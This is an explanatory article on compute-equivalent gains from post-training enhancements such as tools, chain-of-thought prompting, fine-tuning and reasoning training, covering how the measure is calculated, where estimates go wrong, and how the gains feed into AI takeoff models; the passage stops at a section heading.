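# Counting post-training enhancements as compute-equivalent gains in estimates of AI software progress

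## Software progress, effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is the factor by which developers would have to raise training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a web browser answers questions as well as a browserless model with five times the training compute, the browser has a CEG of 5 on those questions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* because techniques that help with different tasks are otherwise hard to compare. The CEG is also relevant to how fast AI software improves, and how fast it might improve once AI systems do the research.

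Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of it usually goes into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of training tokens. By this rule, OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and was trained on about 280 billion tokens, took roughly 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

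Performance improves with training compute in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. They usually state it for the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are positive constants fitted to data. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls along a nearly straight line with slope −α. For language models α is often small, so reducing the loss takes a large increase in compute. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. CEGs can therefore be surprisingly large, because it takes a great deal of compute to match even a modest improvement from another source.

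Most users don't care about loss, though, and test scores rise less predictably with compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others plateau or get worse. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, fits a law that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. A CEG requires a test on which scores rise steadily with compute, because if they do not rise, no amount of compute is equivalent to the improvement.

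### Software progress as a shift of the curve

Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and techniques rather than from more compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI explains it with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. Existing methods form a rising line. A better method reaches every level of capability with less compute, so the line shifts to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures both how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed capability and how much more capability a fixed amount of compute produces.

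Effective compute puts the two sources of progress into one number:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If new software makes training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old software. Effective compute is always measured against a baseline. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), uses 2020 methods as its baseline and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

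The multiplication works with a single factor only if the line moves left by the same factor everywhere, which it may not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better one. They therefore treat the CEG as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) of compute matches the old method with C. A single figure for the gain gives the value of that function at only one amount of compute, and may mislead anyone who applies it to a much larger model.

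Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also fits the definition poorly. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. On the graph, that looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, but the larger model had to exist first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to catch up with existing capabilities, but Ho notes that it does not let a developer with the same largest budget exceed them.

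Effective compute also cannot be calculated until someone chooses a measure of capability, because efficiency means using less compute to reach *equal* capability. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes this and adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught". This is partly because so much of a current model's ability comes from what developers do after pretraining.

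### Post-training enhancements and their gain

Pretraining produces a base model. A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves the model from there without a repeat of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques of 2023 into five kinds, and everyday examples are easy to find:

- Tools: a model that botches long multiplication learns to call a calculator.
- Prompting: the user shows the model a solved example, or tells it to think step by step.
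- Scaffolds: a program around the model splits the planning of a holiday into flights, hotels and budget, hands each part to a copy of the model and keeps notes between steps.
- Solution selection: the model answers the same sum forty times, and the system submits the commonest answer.
- Fine-tuning data: developers gather a small, clean set of worked chemistry problems and train the model a little further on it.

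Reasoning training has since become a separate kind of post-training enhancement. It uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. The kinds of enhancement overlap in practice, since a scaffold often generates several solutions and selects among them.

Most of these techniques take little compute to add. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. However, some of the techniques greatly increase inference compute, which the model uses each time it runs, in one case by a factor of about a hundred. The CEG leaves out this increase because it compares only training compute.

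Ordinary scaling laws are little help in judging such techniques. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) observes that they do not tell a developer what score to expect after post-training from a given pretraining budget. The CEG works around the problem by using the base models' curve as a ruler. It takes four quantities: the training compute C, the score without the enhancement, the score with it, and the compute C′ at which an unenhanced model would match the enhanced score. Then

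CEG = C′ / C

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might score 50% on a mathematics test without a calculator and 60% with one. Larger models of the same family, without calculators, score about 54% at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 60% at 5 × 10²⁴. So C′ is 5 × 10²⁴, C is 10²⁴, and the CEG is 5. On this test, the calculator gives the model the effective compute of a training run five times as large. If the model needed a typical amount of fine-tuning to use the calculator, that fine-tuning took less than 10²² FLOP. Every model in the comparison should make the best use of its training compute, or the ratio will reflect inefficient training as well as the benefit of the calculator.

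An enhancement's CEG depends on how much scores on the chosen test improve with compute. If scores rise by *b* points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the enhancement adds *d* points, then CEG = 10^(d/b). In the example, *d* is 10 and *b* is about 14.3, which gives 5. If tenfold compute added only 7 points, the same calculator with the same ten-point improvement would have a CEG of about 27. A CEG measured on one test also doesn't carry over to others. A calculator does nothing for translation, so its CEG there is 1, whereas five times the training compute would probably help with both. Davidson and colleagues therefore offer the CEG as a rough guide to how significant an enhancement is.

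### From a gain to a rate

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI improves once AI does much of AI research. In the plainest version, from Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the length of a takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth rates of software, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. Without any help from AI in the research, an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year gives a takeoff of eight years. If software doubled one more time each year than the model assumed, the speed would rise by 0.3 orders of magnitude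 a year and the takeoff would shorten to five years.

Software also matters because it can improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. In most simulations of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), software accounts for more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence.

Researchers report software progress in several units, including yearly growth factors and doubling times. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, it doubles every 12 / log₂(*g*) months. Conversely, a doubling time of T months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/T).

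| Yearly factor | Doublings per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.00 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 3× | 1.58 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 4× | 2.00 | 0.60 | 6 months |
| 10× | 3.32 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

When two independent sources of progress combine, their yearly growth factors multiply and their doublings per year add, but their doubling times neither multiply nor add. For example, two sources of 3× a year each combine to give 9× a year, a doubling time of 3.8 months.

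Besides the past growth rate of software, a takeoff model needs an estimate of how progress changes with the amount of research. The returns to software R&D, written *r*, provide this estimate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software also doubles research capacity, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

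At *r* = 1 that ratio is 1, and software grows exponentially at a steady rate. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, so progress keeps slowing. At *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so after a first doubling of one month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Eth and Davidson call this accelerating pattern a software intelligence explosion, and they expect physical limits to end it eventually.

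Estimates of *r* depend on what researchers count as software progress. They divide the number of software doublings over some period by the number of doublings in research effort over the same period. If effort doubles once a year and software improves 4× a year, which is two doublings, *r* is 2. If the modeller excludes one of those two doublings as not being software progress, *r* falls to 1, which is the threshold. A change of that size matters because real estimates are already uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find ranges that extend both above and below 1 for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

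The two measures also use different units. Eth and Davidson count software as doubled when it raises AI's cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. A CEG of 5 means that an enhancement improves performance as much as five times the training compute would, which does not imply that the enhanced model does as much research as five copies of the old one. If each copy of the enhanced model needs more compute to run, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies.

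A modeller who wants to include the calculator in a takeoff model faces three decisions. The first is how large the gain is, since it is 5 in mathematics and 1 in translation, and the model needs a figure for AI research. The second is whether the gain stacks with other improvements. The calculator and a pretraining improvement worth 3× are together worth 15× only if neither weakens the other, and a better base model may already multiply correctly. The third is whether the gain belongs in the rate of software progress at all, since a calculator arrives once and a rate needs a stream of comparable improvements. Practice varies on this third decision. Eth and Davidson note that the training-efficiency trend they start from covers unmodified base models and leaves out enhancements, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies pretraining progress by a further factor for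 enhancements.

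## How to calculate the gain from one enhancement

A researcher can directly measure three of the four quantities in the CEG: the training compute C, the score without the enhancement, and the score with it. The fourth, C′, is the training compute at which a plain model would match the enhanced score. Usually nobody has trained that model, so most of the work is in estimating C′.

Davidson and colleagues, who first set out the procedure, ask for compute-optimal models, in which the developer has split the compute between parameters and training tokens to get the best score. They used published results for fourteen enhancements to models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4, and ran no experiments of their own. Their figures therefore describe models from 2020 to 2023 and may be far off for current ones.

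### Three ways to estimate the matching compute

The easiest case is a small enhanced model that outscores a larger plain one. If plain scores rise with compute, a plain model would need more compute than the larger model had in order to match the enhanced score. This gives a lower bound:

CEG > C(larger plain model) / C(smaller enhanced model)

Toolformer, for example, is GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-J about 1.5 × 10²², so the CEG on those tests is more than (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²), or about 20. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat was OPT-66B, so the CEG is only shown to be more than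 7. On translation, the tools did not significantly improve performance, so the CEG is 1.

This bound doesn't use the small model's score without the enhancement, which is one of the three measurable quantities. If plain GPT-J had already beaten GPT-3 on dates, the formula would still attribute a factor of 20 to the tools. This is a concern here because GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different developers and differ in more than compute. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two cases in which they had to compare models from different families.

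If no enhanced model clearly beats a larger model without the enhancement, one that nearly matches it can still give a rough point estimate of the CEG. Google's Minerva models are PaLM models trained further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text with its mathematical notation preserved. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the science and mathematics questions of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. All the PaLM models trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the larger PaLM used about 9 times as much as the 62-billion-parameter one (540 / 62). Because Minerva fell slightly short, its CEG on these tests is a little under 9. Davidson and colleagues accept such an estimate only when the gap in scores is small compared with the full range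 of scores that scaling produces.

The most general method fits a curve to the plain models. If P = f(C) describes how their score P depends on compute, the inverse function f⁻¹ converts any score back into compute, and

CEG = f⁻¹(P of the enhanced model) / C of the enhanced model

Davidson and colleagues ask for plain models at three or more scales before they trust such a fit. On the two easier tests, where Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter model, the fit gives a CEG of about 5. This is a little over half the factor we would get by treating the two models' scores as equal.

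Their estimate for process supervision shows the arithmetic, though it rests on only two scales. The technique improves a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. Developers had usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right, which rewards flawed reasoning that happens to end well. In process supervision, people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and the verifier learns from those marks. It raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, about 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points correspond to 8/20 of that distance:

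CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The compute-equivalent gain is sensitive to small errors in the scores. An improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of about 5, and an improvement of 10 points a gain of about 14. The gain also depends on the baseline, which here already had a verifier, so the gain over a bare model would be different.

### The 2023 estimates

The table lists six of the survey's results. The one-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. The inference cost is the compute used to run the enhanced system, as a multiple of what it used before the enhancement.

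| Enhancement | Test | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | > 20 | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Retrieval of similar text from a database | Predicting Wikipedia text | > 43 | < 3.3% | < 1.1× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (PaLM) | Several reasoning tests | > 9 | none | 10× |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | GSM8K | > 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |
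| Process supervision of a verifier | Mathematics | about 8 | about 0.001% | 1× |
| Minerva's fine-tuning | Easier tests; harder mathematics | about 5; > 67 | about 10% | 1× |

Davidson and colleagues summarise their findings as gains of 5 to 20 times for less than 1% of the training compute. Minerva's fine-tuning used far more than 1%, but still too little to change its CEG much. Adding 10% to the enhanced model's compute would lower the bound from 67 to about 61.

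The lower bounds in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the techniques, because each is a ratio between the sizes of models that happened to exist. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a comparison with the largest can only give a bound of about 9 or 67. An enhancement with a gain of 10 and one with a gain of 60 could therefore both appear as "> 9". The bound of 26 is the ratio between GPT-3's sizes of 6.7 and 175 billion.

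The figures also tend to be high because Davidson and colleagues generally kept the largest CEG they could find on each benchmark. The retrieval figure, for example, is the largest from four datasets. On a second dataset, the same technique had bounds of 8 and 17, depending on model size, and on the other two it made almost no difference.

The table does not include human work. It lists process supervision at only 0.001% of training compute, but the method also required about 800,000 labels for individual reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

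### How the estimate goes wrong

On MATH, a set of hard competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which gives a lower bound on the gain of 540 / 8, or more than 67. The fitted line gives 1,700. Even for the smallest Minerva, that would mean a plain model needs 25 times the compute of the largest PaLM to match it, and there was no data at that scale to check the line against. The line may well be the wrong shape, since scores on a hard test often stay low for a while and then climb quickly. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these fitted values implausibly high. The bound of 67 does not depend on the shape of the curve beyond the largest PaLM, so it is the figure to use.

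Gundlach and colleagues measured how sensitive such extrapolations can be. Using experiments on models of under 30 million parameters, they projected that a decade of better pretraining algorithms gave a combined gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute. They then varied the difference in slope between the Transformer and the older LSTM by 25% in each direction. The projected gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times if the curve was fixed at the low end of the measured range, and from 17 to 2.16 million times if it was not.

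#### Undertrained baselines

Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model a few worked solutions so that it reasons step by step before it answers. With PaLM, it had a CEG of about 9 on two sets of mathematical word problems and more than 67 on an artificial task of joining letters together. The factor of 9 is too high because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size. A widely used rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM had 98, the 62-billion version 13, and the 540-billion version only 1.4. The largest model therefore scored lower than its compute should have allowed, and a well-trained plain model could have matched it with less compute.

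Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic, using scores that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023 for models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. The gains were much smaller: 1.2 on MMLU, between 1.3 and 1.7 on five other tests, and 2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

The drop in the gain from 9 to below 2 can't be attributed to better training of the baseline alone, because the tests changed as well. Chain-of-thought prompting helps most with mathematics, and most of the new tests involve little of it. The one exception was AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where the CEG calculation failed. Without the prompt, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and gave a CEG of 0.05. This would make adding the prompt equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%, although the prompt raised the larger model's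 score by more than ten points.

The new estimates also depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that both models were trained on the same number of tokens, which they made when fitting the scores against the number of parameters. If the developer instead increased tokens in proportion to parameters, compute would grow with the square of the number of parameters, and gains of 1.2 to 2 would become 1.4 to 4. So chain-of-thought prompting probably gave a gain of less than 9 outside mathematics, but we can't determine its gain within mathematics from the two estimates.

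Later results vary even more. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), telling Meta's Llama 3.1 to reason before answering lowered its accuracy on one test from 30.0% to 27.4%. On the paper's second, independently built test, it scored 12.8% without reasoning and 36.3% with it.

#### Flat and falling curves

AQuA is an extreme case of a common problem. In the formula 10^(d/b), *d* is the gain from the enhancement and *b* is the number of points that ten times the compute would add. As *b* approaches zero, the CEG goes to infinity, however small *d* is. A huge CEG may therefore mean that the enhancement is very good, or that more compute does little for that test. Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG as undefined wherever the baseline stops improving before it reaches the target score. Reporting *d* and *b* next to the ratio makes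 the problem visible.

The scores of plain pretrained models often don't rise steadily with compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compared official pretrained models with the best post-trained models at each level of compute. The best post-trained scores rose consistently with compute, but the pretrained scores frequently did not when compared across model families. This suggests using lightly fine-tuned models as the baseline. The calculation would then measure the gain over light fine-tuning, which is different from the gain over a base model and probably smaller.

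Sometimes the baseline falls only because of how the test is marked. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs on Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. Before this further training, the models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 19.6%, 31.2%, 10.7% and 75.8% on GSM8K. The 3-billion-parameter model often wrote its answers in the wrong format, and it scored 62.9% under more lenient marking.

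After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the smallest model scored 34.0%, well above the strict score of the 3-billion model. A survey that applied the lower-bound rule to these numbers would report that fine-tuning was worth at least a sixfold increase in model size. If the survey used the lenient score of 62.9% instead, the rule would give no lower bound, because the fine-tuned model scored below it.

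#### What counts as plain

Calculating a CEG also requires a score from the model without the enhancement, which has become harder to get for chain-of-thought prompting because many models now reason unprompted. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and a commercial flagship. On GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned without being asked 41% of the time, compared with 27% for its 8-billion-parameter relative and 0% for the largest Mistral model. The most accurate model in the study reasoned in four out of five cases when asked to answer mathematics questions directly.

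If the "plain" score already includes some reasoning, the measured gain is too small, by an amount that varies between models. Switching only the baseline changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. Evaluators can force a direct answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short, but this can also affect some models' answers in other ways, so neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

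For other techniques, it is easy to choose a baseline that is too weak. One method in the 2023 survey has a model write coding puzzles and solutions, keeps the solutions that run correctly, and fine-tunes on them. Its CEG was more than 22 compared with no fine-tuning on code. But in a related experiment, fine-tuning on unchecked solutions raised the score from 7.5% to 21.5%, and fine-tuning on checked ones raised it to 38.2%, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on checking.

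#### Favourable tests

Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique's inventors choose the benchmarks and are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. Such selection probably accounts for much of one of the highest figures in the survey, a CEG of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The figure is based on how often human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers, which OpenAI had also trained it to maximise. InstructGPT showed no gain on many ordinary language benchmarks.

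Li's experiments show how narrow such gains can be. Five training methods that used GSM8K's training problems differed by 19.3 points on the GSM8K test, but by only 0.54 points on MATH and 0.47 on three tests of general reasoning. No method changed the average score on the general tests by more than 0.3 points. A CEG calculated from GSM8K alone would be accurate for that test but badly wrong for almost anything else.

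The choice of metric can determine whether an enhancement seems to help larger models more or less than smaller ones. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gave models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters access to a searchable store of text. This raised the probability assigned to the right answer more for the smaller, less trained models, but it raised accuracy more for the larger, better trained ones.

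### Extra compute to match, or compute saved

A CEG can measure either the extra compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one, or the compute a developer would save by using the enhancement to reach only the plain model's score. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition and note that the second is equally valid. Gundlach and colleagues use the second.

The two answers are equal only if the enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale. In the earlier example, the calculator raised a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a plain model would need 5 times the compute to match that score.

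To find the saving, one moves down the *enhanced* curve to 50%. If larger models make better use of calculators, that curve might rise by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, which makes the saving 10^(10/20), or a factor of about 3.2. If small models benefit most and the curve rises by only 10 points per tenfold increase, the saving is a factor of 10. So the same calculator, tested on the same model, has a gain of 5 under one definition and between 3.2 and 10 under the other.

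Both answers are valid because they measure the horizontal gap between the two curves at different heights, one at a score of 60% and the other at 50%. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) removes the ambiguity by defining the multiplier at a stated level of loss, as the compute one design needs to reach that loss divided by the compute the other needs. Anyone who uses a published CEG in a forecast should find out which level it refers to. The paper also cites earlier findings that some techniques help at small scales but stop helping at larger ones.

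### Controlled measurements

Davidson and colleagues ended by calling for proper experiments, with one family of models, compute-optimal training, the enhancement tested at several scales, and benchmarks chosen in advance. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up from SaferAI, likewise concluded that the existing data were insufficient. Its stated limitations included problems with the CEG itself and reliance on an ill-defined "average task".

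Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, came closest to that design. They trained models at five levels of compute, then let each model look up passages in the datasets it had trained on while it answered questions. Where a model had seen all of that data, it could gain only by using familiar data better. Results on MMLU were similar when the models searched only a subset about the size of what they had actually seen, and when the search excluded passages that overlapped with the test questions.

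The calculation uses an S-shaped curve fitted to the plain models' MMLU scores, with a floor of 25% for random guessing and a ceiling of 94%. Inverting the curve gives the compute a plain model would need to reach a given score. At the largest budget, for example, retrieval raised the score from 76.3% to 81.9%. The model had used 7.34 × 10²³ FLOP, and by the curve a plain model would need 2.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 81.9%. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, 2.9.

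| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score | With retrieval | Published gain | Gain with both scores on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The published gains average 4.9. They rise and then fall, and Fang and colleagues infer that retrieval benefits at first from a better base model and then faces diminishing returns. The last column casts some doubt on this. The second plain model scored better than the fitted curve predicts for its compute, and the largest scored worse, so even if retrieval had done nothing, the published method would have given a gain of about 1.5 for the second model and 0.7 for the largest.

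Converting *both* scores into compute with the same curve removes this error, because the plain and the enhanced system share the same base model. The gain then falls from about 8 to about 4 and levels off over the three largest budgets. This affects forecasts, because a gain that is steady at 4 would be much larger at today's scales than one that is shrinking past 3. Five models and an assumed ceiling are not enough to decide between the two patterns with confidence. However, Fang and colleagues' later figures for Llama 3.1 8B match the two-score method, with a gain of 2.8 for basic retrieval and 2.1 for taking the majority answer from several attempts.

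Even within one exam, the gain varied by subject, averaging 2.5 in the humanities, 3.5 in the social sciences, 6.2 in science and mathematics, and 9.3 in the remaining subjects. These figures leave out the compute that went into two small Qwen models that find and rank the passages.

No study here applies the whole design to fine-tuning, but several apply parts of it. In Li's experiments, fine-tuning on worked solutions raised GSM8K scores by 14.4 points for the smallest model, 23.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 0.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. SimPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was the weakest of the five main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, so a developer who compared methods only on small models would have picked the wrong one for the 7-billion-parameter model.

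In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large teacher model answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, then fine-tuned students of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained with reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter student trained without it. Judged by parameter count alone, adding reasoning looks equivalent to making the model more than four times larger.

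However, the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long and took correspondingly more compute to train on. With equal fine-tuning compute, plain fine-tuning of a larger model usually worked as well or better. The CEG compares total training compute, most of which usually goes into pretraining, so reasoning training can have a CEG well above 1 and still be a poor use of fine-tuning compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which would be far too expensive with large language models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations, a simple formula fitted the results:

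score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(reinforcement-learning compute / reference compute)

The slope *g* was larger for models that had trained on more games. Reinforcement learning therefore helped better-pretrained models more, and no single CEG could describe its effect. A smaller experiment on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern.

The gain also depended on the metric. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt. It did little for the share that the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts, for which more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for one model size. At 32%, a CEG that ignored the compute used for the enhancement would be seriously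 misleading.

Other experiments that report a CEG concern pretraining. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three standard improvements together were equivalent to using about 3.5 times the compute. The post is based on a preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which measured the loss after 50,000 training steps at two small scales. Josephson did not test prompting or fine-tuning and calls the existing estimates for inference-time techniques "potentially dated".

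### A checklist

A controlled measurement of one enhancement should meet these conditions:

1. The plain models come from one family, with the same data and near-optimal training, at four or more levels of compute. The levels should be close together. *LeRoPE* (2026), which measures a change to how Transformers encode word order, notes that straight lines between levels a factor of ten or more apart overestimate the gain. Loss falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two distant points lies above the true curve and reaches any given loss too late.
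2. The largest plain model scores higher than the enhanced model. If none does, the researcher reports a lower bound and does not extrapolate.
3. The researcher tests the enhancement at every level of compute, and states whether the gain is extra compute to match or compute saved, and at what score.
4. The method gives a CEG of 1 for an enhancement that does nothing. To check, one puts each plain model's own score through the fitted curve and compares the result with its actual compute.
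5. The researcher chooses the tests before seeing results, and includes some that the enhancement does not target.
6. Prompts and marking are the same for every model. Li used no solved examples in the prompt for the smallest model and eight for the 1.5- and 7-billion ones, which makes their scores harder to place on one curve. Marking each answer both strictly and leniently would catch formatting problems.
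7. Someone reads a sample of the plain model's answers to make sure that it is not already using the technique.
8. The compute for fine-tuning counts towards the enhanced model's total. Inference compute and human labour appear beside the CEG.
9. The result has an error range from repeated runs. At 3 billion parameters, one of Li's methods varied by about 2 points between runs. On a test where ten times the compute adds 7 points, an error of 2 points changes the CEG by a factor of 1.9 in either direction, so a measured gain of 5 could be anything from 2.6 to 9.7.

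## How much of the gain from reasoning models is software

A reasoning model differs from its plain counterpart in at least three ways. The developer used a better training method, spent extra compute on that training, and lets the model write far more tokens before it answers. Only the better method is software progress, but the usual CEG calculation combines all three into a single factor.

### An estimate of about ten

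In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed to match o1. They used the fitted-curve method, with a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 at its high-effort setting had a CEG of about 9.

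Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, using two mathematics tests: the hardest level of MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American competition paper. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The estimated compute-equivalent gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. They think this is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these tests.

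The paired models may differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, and if the upgrade includes improvements unrelated to reasoning, the estimated compute-equivalent gain is too high. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a good curve. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained partly using an early version of the reasoning model R1, so it is not a clean baseline.

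The fitted curve, however, makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it rises too steeply. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute came with pretraining methods that were three times as efficient. An improvement that the curve equates with 10 times the compute would then take 30 times the compute if the methods stayed the same. The compute used for reasoning training has little effect by comparison. Ho and Berg think it most likely added less than 20% to total training compute, which would lower a CEG of 9 to no less than 7.5.

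Reasoning improves scores on most tests, but the size of the gain varies. About 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, including GeoBench, where the model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative fiction. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

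Ho and Berg warn that benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks best suited to reasoning training. A later analysis by Epoch AI supports this concern. AI progress accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, but the measures showing this are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

On some tasks the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is probably below 1. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse.

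### Training or longer thinking

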